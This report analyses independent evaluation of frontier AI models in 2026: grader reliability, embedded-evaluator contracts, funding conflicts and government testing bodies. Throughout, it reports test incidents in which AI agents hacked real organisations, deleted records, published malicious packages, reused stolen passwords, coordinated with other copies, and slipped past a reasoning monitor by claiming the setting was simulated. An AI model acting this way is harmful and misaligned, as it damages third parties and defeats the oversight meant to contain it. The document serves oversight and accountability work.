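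This works poorly for rare failures. If the experts check 500 runs that the grader called harmless and agree every time, the grader could still have missed failures in up to 0.6% of such runs by the 3 ÷ n rule, or about 60 in 10,000. A grader that agrees with the experts on nearly every run can also raise many false alarms. If one run in 10,000 contains a real attack and the grader wrongly flags 1% of the others, it will raise about 100 false alarms for each attack.

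Reviewing test records can be a large task. After finding that models had attacked real companies during tests, Anthropic (2026) scanned about 481 million of its records for signs of internet access, then had Claude review the 9.2 million that remained. The search found the four incidents that Anthropic already knew about and no others as serious. An earlier automated search of about 141,000 records had found only three because it overlooked a set of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic discovered the fourth while assembling records for an outside investigation by METR.

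Anthropic also tested whether its monitors would have caught the incidents. The filters on one of its public models would have blocked all three incidents it studied in depth, and the filters in its coding product would have blocked two. A monitor that reads models' reasoning would have missed the attack by Mythos 5, because the model kept writing that its surroundings were simulated and the monitor treated this as true. These results are useful, but catching three incidents out of three is consistent with a true detection rate as low as 37%.

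The same episode shows why it is risky to have a developer's model grade models from the same family. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million records of Claude's behaviour, just as METR relied on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse an attack that other copies had joined. Models from the same family may accept the same bad excuses. Two graders that each miss 10% of failures for unrelated reasons will together miss 1%, but if they miss the same failures, they will together still miss 10%.

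Using a grader from another company should reduce the overlap but would not remove it. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that models from several providers gave invalid reasons for carrying on with an attack. Evaluators can also hide the model's reasoning from one of the graders, so that it judges only what the model did. They can also plant known failures among the records and count how many each grader finds.

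### Tests that reached real systems

Large-scale hacking tests are dangerous if the model can reach the internet. In AISI's July incident, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took such actions in 9 of its 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of its 35, according to AISI. The standard calculation gives a plausible range of about 10% to 36% for Mythos 5's rate. The true uncertainty is greater because the runs were not independent; one agent left public messages telling others how to reuse its accounts, and later agents found and followed them.

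AISI ended all the runs within an hour of the alert and cut off internal access to its most capable models. It worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left behind and notify the users they had contacted. Eastern Eye reports that AISI also informed the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, and suspended further tests of Mythos.

Irregular's tests did more damage. EDRM's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* (2026) reports that the company operated the test environments in separate incidents disclosed by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that models from all three developers reached the internet and compromised outside organisations. Irregular attributes most of the problems to internet access it had left open by mistake. It had also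 given a fictional target a name that matched a real website.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes what happened to three organisations. Claude Opus 4.7 got into a database containing several hundred rows of one company's live data, and Anthropic later reported that the model had deleted records. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, then used stolen passwords to enter a security company's infrastructure. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one. Anthropic could initially reach only two of the organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

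These three incidents involved 6 of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed, or about 1 in 23,500. An evaluator who read a random 1,000 of the records would have had a 4% chance of finding at least one of the six, and would have needed to read about 55,000 for a 95% chance. Irregular also puts the rate below 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations. A test supplier that checks only a small sample will usually miss a failure this rare.

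The incidents also show how little one run reveals about a model. The research model stopped its attack after it identified the target as real, which Anthropic at first cautiously took as a sign of progress. But the model continued the attack in most of the researchers' replays of that run.

### Pauses and new rules

Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on 23 July and had resumed both internal and external ones under new conditions by 31 August. AISI paused its highest-risk hacking tests after the July incident and could resume most testing only around 1 October, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

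Developers kept releasing models during AISI's pause. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, reported on 9 September that Anthropic had bypassed the institute for the first time. The overlap with the pause does not prove a causal link. But at 20 releases a year, any evaluator that stops for two months would miss three or four.

Anthropic now asks outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced hacking safeguards to follow a set of practices. By default, the test must run in a hardened sandbox that connects only to the model. Before starting, the evaluator should confirm that the task has a solution and have the model try to break out of the sandbox under close supervision. The prompt has to state what is out of bounds, and a live monitor should end any run in which the model crosses those limits.

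These rules would probably have prevented the incidents at Irregular, where blocking internet access would have been enough. But they also make some tests less realistic, because real attackers use the internet to find tools and information about their targets. Anthropic allows exceptions if it and the evaluator can reliably detect and stop a run that goes beyond its agreed scope. AISI also still allows internet access but now requires a specific reason for it.

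Meeting such rules costs about the same however many tests an organisation runs. Suppose a secure facility and the staff to monitor it cost $2 million a year. An evaluator that does 40 assessments a year spends $50,000 on security for each, while one that does four spends $500,000. AISI has far more money than most evaluators, but it still needed several of its own teams and help from the National Cyber Security Centre to complete the first phase of its security improvements.

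Universities and small nonprofits can still test public models with their safeguards on, since Anthropic's rules do not cover that work. They can also write questions, check published results and study records that others share. But the most dangerous abilities show up fully only when the safeguards are off, and few organisations can now test for them safely. For *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a paper supported by Google, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) consulted 39 experts on how to give outsiders secure access.

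Restricting these tests to a few well-equipped organisations should make accidents rarer, but a mistake at one of them can then affect several developers at once, as one at Irregular did.

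## Who pays, who sets the terms and who may publish

According to Kalkar and colleagues, frontier developers largely control what evaluators assess, who does the work, who pays for it and what the public sees. A developer can benefit from this control without falsifying anything, by choosing among honest evaluators and honest findings. Outsiders may therefore have little reason to trust a result even when the test was sound.

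Suppose a model has a flaw that each of five evaluators independently has a 20% chance of missing. A developer that hires one of them has a 20% chance of getting a clean report. If it hires all five and publishes only the most favourable report, the chance rises to 67%. That report would accurately describe what the evaluator found, but readers could not interpret it properly without knowing about the other four.

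Nobody has accused OpenAI of doing this with the four organisations it signed up in November 2026, but its agreements with them leave many of these choices to OpenAI.

### Choosing the evaluator

OpenAI selected the organisations. It must also approve the staff Transluce sends, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflict-of-interest problems, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. The company has good reason to check people who will see unreleased models, but a developer could use the same power to keep out someone it expected to be critical.

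Some of the evaluators already knew OpenAI well. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), the new pilot builds on joint work that included stress-testing OpenAI's anti-scheming training. That experience should help Apollo's staff understand the evidence, but it also gives them a working relationship to protect, and they may find it harder to criticise methods they have already helped to test.

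Goodfire is the least like an auditor. Its researchers will monitor OpenAI's training runs and help to fix unwanted behaviour. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although it will publish some of what it learns. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares this to contract work and cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but the possibility of another offer gives it a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI.

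### What the evaluators may see

In September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's systems. The table compares the terms for Apollo Research and Transluce. Some details about Apollo come from UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays reporting by TechCrunch.

| | Apollo Research | Transluce |
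|---|---|---|
| Question | Do models try to undermine their own or their successors' alignment or controls, and would anyone notice? | How well do OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating for reward? |
| Duration | Four months, with a team of six | Six weeks from early December, with a fuller assessment planned for early 2027 |
| Material | Relevant code and data, results of training runs, and versions of models saved during training | A handful of models, selected internal tests, many past transcripts and OpenAI's written safety arguments |
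| Contact with staff | Employees OpenAI has authorised; Apollo can suggest others | Researchers OpenAI has approved |
| Limits on access | OpenAI can withhold material for technical, security or intellectual property reasons | Transluce can ask for more, and OpenAI decides |

METR's main task is to look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that the company's tests and monitors missed. METR can choose what to investigate within the agreed limits, and will have access to training records and versions of the model saved during the run. A further assessment of OpenAI's monitoring system had only preliminary agreement in November.

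METR had asked for more in October, when it proposed that evaluators should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed scope was "less expansive", as Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out. Mother Jones also has a conflict of interest, which it discloses, because its parent company has sued OpenAI.

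Other critics focused on contact with staff. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* reports that if an employee who is not on the approved list approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees at all. She also objected that none of them could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

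OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no agreed standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said evaluators could ask to speak to people not on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

The critics are right that this is less than Altman promised. Transluce says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. How much this matters depends on what the auditor is trying to find out. To judge whether OpenAI's alignment tests are any good, Transluce mainly needs the tests and a large sample of results, and it will have at least some of both. Apollo, however, has to find out whether models have tried to subvert their controls during internal use. An engineer may remember an incident that nobody recorded, and Apollo may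 never hear about it if that engineer is not on the list.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Even employees with permission to speak may be afraid to. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three people who worked on safety. According to CNBC (2026), the company said they had violated its policies on accessing and handling sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed OpenAI had dismissed them because of how they communicated with outside evaluators.

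Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for the two organisations that investigated the Hugging Face attack. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. He feared that, as a result, OpenAI would "cut corners on safety behind closed doors". OpenAI disputed his account and said it remained committed to embedding outside assessors. It announced the four agreements the following month.

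The public evidence does not establish who is right. Both accounts could be partly true, because an employee who gives an evaluator useful information may break company policy by doing so. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in controlling who shares its secrets. But whatever the reason for the dismissals, if employees can't tell which conversations are safe, cautious ones will say nothing and evaluators will learn less.

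A written rule could reduce this problem by stating what employees may tell an embedded evaluator and protecting employees who share it. Evaluators also need protection from retaliation. At a 2024 workshop described in Freedom to Tinker's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 2)* (2024), the AI auditor Deb Raji listed the lack of such protection among the main barriers to the work.

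### Who pays

Transluce is not accepting payment from OpenAI for its pilot, but OpenAI will pay for computing and provide devices and a workspace. METR also took no payment for its part in the Hugging Face investigation, but it did receive free computing.

An evaluator that refuses a fee can still depend on the developer for access. METR cannot study an unreleased model without the developer's permission, and an organisation that specialises in such work would lose much of its purpose if developers stopped granting it. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that evaluators need to know whether an unfavourable report would lose them future business.

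Anthropic has chosen to pay its embedded evaluators, and has named the consulting company Accenture as the first. Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, will test safeguards and assess whether models behave in line with human values. The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic promises its evaluators access comparable to an employee's. They would be able to observe training, speak to staff and examine how the company builds and deploys its models.

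However, the two companies have run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025. Each also expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. Accenture could therefore lose much more than the fee for one assessment if a harsh report damaged the relationship. Transluce, by contrast, takes no fee for its pilot with OpenAI but gets narrower access.

Anthropic acknowledges the difficulty and says it is funding Accenture directly because the work is important and urgent, but that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources. It was also discussing pilots with METR and other nonprofits, which would pay for their own work. Paying an evaluator now is defensible because waiting for an ideal funding system would have meant more months without any embedded evaluator. But Accenture has other business with Anthropic, and an evaluator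 without any would have been easier to defend.

Nonprofits can cover their own costs only with outside funding. METR said in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months, compared with total contributions of $13.6 million in 2024. The figures aren't directly comparable, because donors may pay commitments over several years, but METR clearly has much more money than before. It still has fewer than 50 full-time staff. Vals AI, a for-profit evaluator, grew from 8 employees to about 30 in 2026 and announced a $40 million funding round.

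These sums are small beside the companies' budgets. If Accenture spread its $1 billion evenly, it would spend $200 million a year, almost three times everything METR raised in those six months. An evaluator with several donors can survive losing a developer's goodwill. But donors can also influence which risks it studies, and a nonprofit that relies on a single donor depends on that donor instead of on a developer.

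### What evaluators may publish

Developers have good reasons to read a report before the public does. It might describe an unfixed security hole or reveal how the company trains its models. For its *Frontier Risk Report*, METR gave each participating company a private report, and the companies approved which non-public information METR could disclose.

The terms were stricter when METR and Redwood Research examined OpenAI's monitoring system in July and August. According to Reuters, OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the evaluators agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently disclose that it had done so. Readers of the summary therefore could not tell whether something important was missing. METR and Redwood expected later evaluations to be more transparent.

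The November agreements improve on this. Apollo Research will publish two reports, one on whether training rewards subversion and one on testing, internal use and detection. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it can't ask for removals simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can then explain how the removals affect what readers can conclude.

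Apollo Research uses the term "meta-transparency" for the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. It considers this right essential to the pilot and will list the questions it could not assess. Readers can then judge how far to rely on a conclusion, but they still won't have the missing evidence, so they have to trust Apollo's judgement about anything OpenAI removes.

Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for a week. If the system's logs show the gap, Apollo can report it. If there are no logs, Apollo needs OpenAI's confirmation. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can say only that OpenAI refused and how this limits the conclusions.

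This rule protects OpenAI from having a mistaken remark published as fact. But what only employees know is often not written down, so publishing it requires the company's agreement. A fairer version would give OpenAI a deadline for correcting the engineer's account and then let Apollo publish it as unconfirmed.

Transluce has editorial control over its report, but OpenAI has the right to request the removal of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce can say publicly if any removals significantly affected its conclusions. It will also report what additional access it requested and whether OpenAI granted it, so a refusal of a reasonable request will at least be public.

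The largest gap in Transluce's terms is that it will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally but is not allowed to publish any results about it. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were copies of such a model. If Transluce found similar behaviour in another internal model, it could not tell the public.

The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full, unredacted findings, so Transluce can still reach someone other than OpenAI's executives. Transluce can also raise disputes with the committee directly. This is valuable if the committee is willing to overrule management. Outsiders will find it hard to judge whether it does, because they will not see the findings it received.

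### The Forum's minimum conditions

On 18 September, before either company had settled its terms, the AI Evaluator Forum published *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which lists five conditions those terms should include. More than 100 people have signed it, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. The table compares the five conditions with the arrangements that followed.

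| What the Forum asks for | What OpenAI and Anthropic have arranged |
|---|---|
| Evaluators with editorial control, no significant other business with the developer and no payment that depends on their findings | Transluce takes no payment and has editorial control; Accenture has a joint business group with Anthropic |
| Several evaluators with different expertise, free to say where they disagree | OpenAI has four, with mostly separate tasks; Anthropic has named one |
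| Openness about methods, findings and terms, with narrow, temporary redactions and direct contact with the board | Transluce can contact a board committee, but OpenAI can request the removal of any non-public information |
| Protection from retaliation, including lawsuits, and funding that survives an unfavourable report | Transluce has no fee to lose, but OpenAI decides on its requests for more access |
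| Access equal to that of highly privileged employees, including private conversations with relevant staff | Anthropic promises access comparable to an employee's; Transluce says it does not have this at OpenAI |

A fixed fee from a developer would satisfy the Forum's first condition if the evaluator received it regardless of the findings. Accenture's other business with Anthropic is the clearer breach.

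The second condition is easy to meet formally, but four evaluators who each examine a different question cannot check one another's answers. A developer could let two of them study the same question separately, so that readers could learn from any disagreement. This would take more staff time for both the developer and the evaluators.

Many of the signatories work for organisations that would gain from better access and funding, which is a reason to examine the conditions closely, although none of the conditions guarantees any particular organisation a contract. The conditions also don't address the problem raised by the dismissals. They would protect evaluators from retaliation and let them have candid conversations with staff, but they don't expressly protect the staff who speak candidly.

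OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for disclosing conflicts of interest and for cooling-off periods. These address some of the same concerns, but OpenAI wrote them and can change them for the next phase.

### The comparison with financial auditing

Companies also pay the accountants who audit their books, and investors still rely on those audits. Defenders of paid evaluation can reasonably ask why AI evaluation should be different.

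The evidence from financial auditing is mixed. *The Relation between Auditors' Fees for Nonaudit Services and Earnings Management* (Frankel, Johnson and Nelson, 2002) found that companies that paid their auditors more for non-audit work were more likely to report profits that just met or beat expectations, which can be a sign that managers have adjusted the accounts. But *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?* (DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam, 2002) found no link between such fees and auditors' willingness to warn that a client might fail. Auditors also have reputations to protect and can face lawsuits over careless opinions.

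Letting companies choose their auditor also seems to affect the opinions they receive. In *Do Companies Successfully Engage in Opinion-Shopping?* (2000), Lennox estimated that British companies would have received unfavourable opinions more often if they had made the opposite decision about whether to change auditors. All three studies compare companies that made their own choices, so other differences between those companies may explain part of the results.

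An experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India, gives stronger evidence. Factories there normally chose and paid the firms that measured their emissions. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo et al., 2013) tested a different system on a randomly selected group of factories. Each factory was randomly assigned an auditor. The auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool, and someone else repeated some of their measurements. Auditors under this system were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories went on to pollute less.

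The experiment changed several things at once, so the repeated measurements may have contributed as much to the improvement as the source of the money did. Measurements are also harder to repeat on an AI model than on a chimney's smoke, because a second evaluator may get a different result from the same model by using a different prompt or more computing power.

Financial auditing has protections that AI evaluation mostly lacks, many of them adopted after the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001. Enron had hidden large debts, and in 2000 it paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002. At companies listed on American stock exchanges, a committee of independent directors must now hire and oversee the auditor. The auditor cannot sell the client many kinds of consulting, and its lead partner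 must step aside after five years. Executives may not mislead or pressure the auditor, and a board created by the act inspects audit firms.

By those standards, Accenture's position at Anthropic looks more like Andersen's at Enron than like a modern auditor's, because Accenture has other business with Anthropic to lose. Accenture won't necessarily behave as Andersen did, but outsiders have to rely on its integrity in a situation where auditing law no longer requires investors to rely on an auditor's.

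Financial auditors also have detailed accounting rules to check a company's books against. An AI evaluator who finds that a model misbehaves in 2% of tests has no comparable rule for deciding whether the model passes, which leaves more room for pressure over how the finding is worded. New rules on who pays would not remove that pressure, although laws and licensing schemes might eventually set the missing standards.

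A listed American company that changes its auditor must promptly tell investors and disclose any significant disagreement with the former auditor. A similar rule for AI developers would be easy to adopt now. It would have required Anthropic to explain why it did not give Mythos 5.1 to the UK's AI Security Institute in September, and it would make it harder for a developer to hire five evaluators and mention only one.

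## What government bodies can do today

To check a frontier model, a government needs the right to access it, people who can test it and the freedom to publish what they find. America's car safety regulator has all three. It crash-tests cars, publishes the results and sets national standards. No public body yet does all of this for AI. The table compares the three main bodies as of early December 2026.

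| | CAISSI (US) | AI Security Institute (UK) | AI Office (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal power | None to compel developers | None to compel developers | Can demand information and access, order changes or a withdrawal, and impose fines |
| Money | $10 million a year | £66 million a year, plus £120 million announced in October | €46.5 million, by a 2025 count |
| Technical staff | Tiny overall, with recent departures | More than 100 | Most of the 40 or so people in its safety unit |
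| Access to models | Before release, from developers that agree | Before release, from developers that agree | By law since 2 August, including source code |
| Published results | Stopped publishing in 2026 | Regular reports on named models | Guidance for developers, and joint tests with other countries |

Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reports the EU sum, which is not an annual budget, and compares it with the £100 million that the UK institute (AISI) started with.

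### The United States

ABC News puts CAISSI's budget at about one-eighth of AISI's. If thorough testing costs roughly $900,000 per release, $10 million a year would pay for testing about 11 releases and leave nothing for other work.

The centre has also had trouble keeping a leader. In April, the government hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of CAISSI's parent institute is now also acting director. By August, members of Congress were asking why the centre had suddenly stopped publishing its reports on AI systems. Partners still publish some of its work, such as Scale AI's DualChem results in October.

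Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Both spoke anonymously, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. Critics fear officials will soften findings to suit the technology industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. While CAISSI publishes nothing, outsiders can do little to find out who is right.

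In June, Trump signed an executive order telling national security agencies to build a second system, a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The government asks developers for access to any model above a secret threshold for up to 30 days before they first release it to selected "trusted partners". The full 30 days would include about 21 working days, enough to meet the 20-day minimum in the AEF-1 standard. But participation is voluntary, and the test does not cover biology or how a model behaves when it acts on its own.

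The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the order for letting the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) both set the threshold and decide which models cross it. Nobody outside the process has the expertise and access to catch a mistake. Keeping the test itself secret is reasonable, but it doesn't justify giving one official both jobs.

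The order also means that CAISI's budget understates what the American government can do. The NSA has its own hacking specialists, but outsiders cannot tell how many test AI models or how well they do it.

In late September, technology executives signed a voluntary White House accord. According to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*, the companies agreed to work with "independent auditors" to assess whether their systems work as their designers intended. They also said they would try to stop their AI tools from hacking other systems in unintended ways. An auditor could use the designers' intent as a standard to fault an agent that goes beyond its task, but that standard is less useful for judging how much a model that works as intended could help an attacker.

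The administration has not said how it will monitor the companies, and the accord gives CAISSI no new power over them. Days later, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force that reports directly to him and is led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its main job is to coordinate federal efforts to keep America ahead in AI.

### The United Kingdom

The AI Security Institute has a budget of £66 million a year and priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing. It spends part of the budget on research and grants rather than testing. By the end of 2025 it had tested more than 30 models. Its results on Claude Mythos Preview, GPT-6 Astra and other named models are among the most detailed that any government has published.

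In October, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for AISI to test new systems and develop technical standards. How much difference this makes depends on how quickly AISI can spend it. The money would nearly triple AISI's budget if spent over one year, but over four years it would add £30 million a year, an increase of about 45%.

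AISI grew quickly partly because the government exempted it from some ordinary rules. It can pay more than other parts of the civil service and hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical jobs. By August 2025 it had about 250 employees, including about 90 technical staff.

However, AISI can neither demand access to a model nor stop its release. It could publish its finding about GPT-6 Astra's unsanctioned attacks, but it could not require OpenAI to fix or delay the model. A developer can also bypass AISI, as Anthropic reportedly did with Mythos 5.1 during AISI's pause in testing.

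Dependence on consent also has an advantage. Developers may be more open about weaknesses with AISI than with a regulator, because AISI cannot fine them, and they get free testing by specialists in return. This works as long as the developer wants to know what the tests find.

AISI is also part of a government department, so ministers could pressure it in the way critics fear at CAISI. Its published accounts of its own mistakes, including the July incident, suggest this has not happened so far.

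### The European Union

*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes three stages in which the Office can use its powers. If the Office suspects, for example, that a developer has underestimated its model's hacking ability, it can first demand the developer's test results and other documents. If these are not enough, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, using the model's programming interface or source code. It can also begin an evaluation after a warning from its Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts. If it finds a breach or a serious risk, it can require the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the market.

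The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Google's parent company, Alphabet, 3% would be more than €9 billion. Before taking the last step, the Office can negotiate, and the Commission can make a developer's promises legally binding.

These powers may not cover every important model. The AI Act's duties apply mainly to companies that place models on the EU market. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, says the rules cover a model's whole life cycle, but it is uncertain whether the Office could demand access to a model that a company never intends to release, such as the prototype behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

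The Office first used its powers in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Mondaq describes two sets of requests. In the first, the Office asked about safety, security, independent external evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. In the second, it asked more than 30 companies about copyright and their training data.

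Other reports blur this distinction. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that the Commission is reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, about their safety and security measures. If Mondaq is right, that number overstates how many companies had to answer for their safety tests. OpenAI and Anthropic did receive requests for information about attacks by their models, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*, but a request does not mean that the Commission has found a breach.

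The Commission was still reviewing the replies on 11 October, about seven weeks after the first requests. All the steps made public by early December belonged to the first stage, so nobody yet knows how well the Office would carry out an evaluation against a developer's wishes.

The Commission's record with social media companies suggests that this could take a while. Within months of gaining powers over large platforms in 2023, it opened formal proceedings against X, and later against TikTok, Meta and others. None of these cases led to a fine in the first year. Christoph argues that the cases still made companies take the rules more seriously.

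### The Code of Practice and outside evaluators

Developers can show they comply with the AI Act by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which the EU published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral have signed it, but as of May 2026, Meta had not. Companies that don't sign still have to obey the law, and can expect more requests for information.

The Code's safety chapter asks signatories to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate their most capable models, in addition to the companies' own tests. A company can skip the outside evaluation if the model is at least as safe as a comparable one that has already been through the process, or if the company searched early for evaluators, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody suitable. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the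 risk is acceptable.

The second exception is important because there are so few evaluators. A company that offers four days of access and a restrictive contract might truthfully report that nobody suitable accepted. The Office would have to examine the terms it offered to tell whether the search was serious, and the Office's August questions about external evaluations suggest that it intends to. The Code also lets companies choose their evaluators, so the resulting conflicts of interest remain.

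The Office has another source of information that private evaluators lack. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a secure tool through which people who work with AI developers can report possible violations in confidence. An engineer who is afraid to speak to an embedded evaluator could use it to report an undocumented incident to the Office. These tips are useful only if the Office has staff with the time and knowledge to follow them up.

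### Hiring in Brussels

In mid-2026, the European Commission's AI Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Most of the unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gives a slightly lower figure of 36 for the unit that evaluates models.

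Transformer explained in 2025 why the Office struggles to hire. Advertised salaries ranged from about $55,000 to $120,000 and were lightly taxed, while technical staff at leading AI companies can earn more than a million dollars. Recruits must be EU citizens, and there is informal pressure to balance nationalities. Hiring takes months, and some candidates accept other jobs while they wait. At least two people had left the Office for AISI that year.

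Hiring can be slow. Applications for the post of lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024. The Commission announced the appointment of Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, on 30 July 2026, three days before the AI Office's enforcement powers took effect.

The Office's duties keep growing. It supervises AI products made by the same company as the underlying model, as well as AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. On 2 December it also began helping national authorities enforce a ban on AI systems that create sexual images of people without their consent (The Brussels Times, *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback*, 2026). Because of these duties, the 100 or so staff outside the safety unit are not available as extra model testers.

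### Is power really separate from capacity?

These figures suggest a mismatch. The body with the strongest powers is still building its staff, while the best-resourced tester depends on developers' consent.

AISI has at least twice as many technical staff as the EU AI Office's safety unit, but its three years of building tests and software are stronger evidence that it is the more capable evaluator. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) reports that in published joint tests by the international network of government institutes, the EU AI Office mostly ran tests that others had designed. A body that mostly runs other people's tests would find it hard to investigate a danger for which nobody has yet written a test.

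The EU's staff shortage matters less for some tasks. A few capable people can read a developer's internal test results, which the law lets the Office demand. The Office can also appoint outside experts for difficult evaluations. But Christoph warns that there are even fewer qualified independent evaluators than staff in the safety unit. Many of these evaluators also work with the developers they would have to examine.

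AISI's lack of power to compel access matters less than one might expect in ordinary cases, because developers have repeatedly given it unreleased models with the filters that block hacking requests switched off. The EU has not yet shown that it can compel the same access. AISI also needs no permission to study open-weight models. It found that two recent ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier.

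AISI's lack of power matters most when a developer is in a hurry or expects bad news, because the developer can then refuse to cooperate. The mismatch between expertise and power would therefore show mainly in a dispute. AISI might find a serious danger and be unable to act on it. The AI Office could act, but it might have to rely on someone else's technical evidence and defend it in court against a developer that knows the model far better.

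CAISI has no legal power and much less money than AISI, although it is in the same country as most of the leading developers.

### Countries without access to developers

Most governments have neither AISI's invitations nor the EU's powers. Adan and colleagues examined how some of them still take part in evaluation. They studied 12 African projects from between 2022 and 2025, and the roles of all ten members of the international network in its three published joint tests.

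For the network's 2025 test of AI agents, researchers from Kenya's institute built tasks and tools on fraud, phishing and impersonation, and translated test data into Kiswahili. Their local knowledge was useful because testers in London might not know what a convincing Kenyan scam looks like. But Singapore and the UK led the exercise and its main testing, and there is no record that Kenya ran any of the models.

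Adan and colleagues distinguish between deciding what to test and controlling the computing, money and model access needed to test it. In their African cases, evaluators who decided what to test but didn't control these resources never achieved more than partial independence. Suppose a university designs a good test and runs it on free credits from a developer. The university can publish its first result, but if the developer doesn't renew the credits, it may be unable to repeat the test on the next model to see whether the problem got better or worse.

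These findings come from publicly documented projects, so they may miss work that governments or companies keep private. The joint tests may also understate what Kenya can do, because it may have been able to run models even though it had no documented role in running them.

A country in this position can still usefully test public models in its own languages, and it can run open-weight models on its own computers if it has enough of them. But it can test a closed model only in its public version, after release and with the safeguards on. To find out what the model can do without safeguards, it has to rely on reports from governments with better access. When CAISSI stops publishing, these countries lose information they cannot gather themselves.

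### How many people does a public auditor need?

Other industries offer a rough guide. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) examines nine mostly American systems of inspection and audit. It finds that government inspectors do more of the work themselves when a failure could hurt many people, the risks are uncertain, the evidence is sensitive and compliance is expensive to check. They also do more when a few large companies dominate the industry.

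The public staff counts for seven of these systems are scaled to an industry with $25 billion in annual revenue, the size of the American generative AI industry in 2024.

| System | Public staff in the US | Staff adjusted to a $25 billion industry |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity at nuclear plants | 40 | 1,250 to 2,000 |
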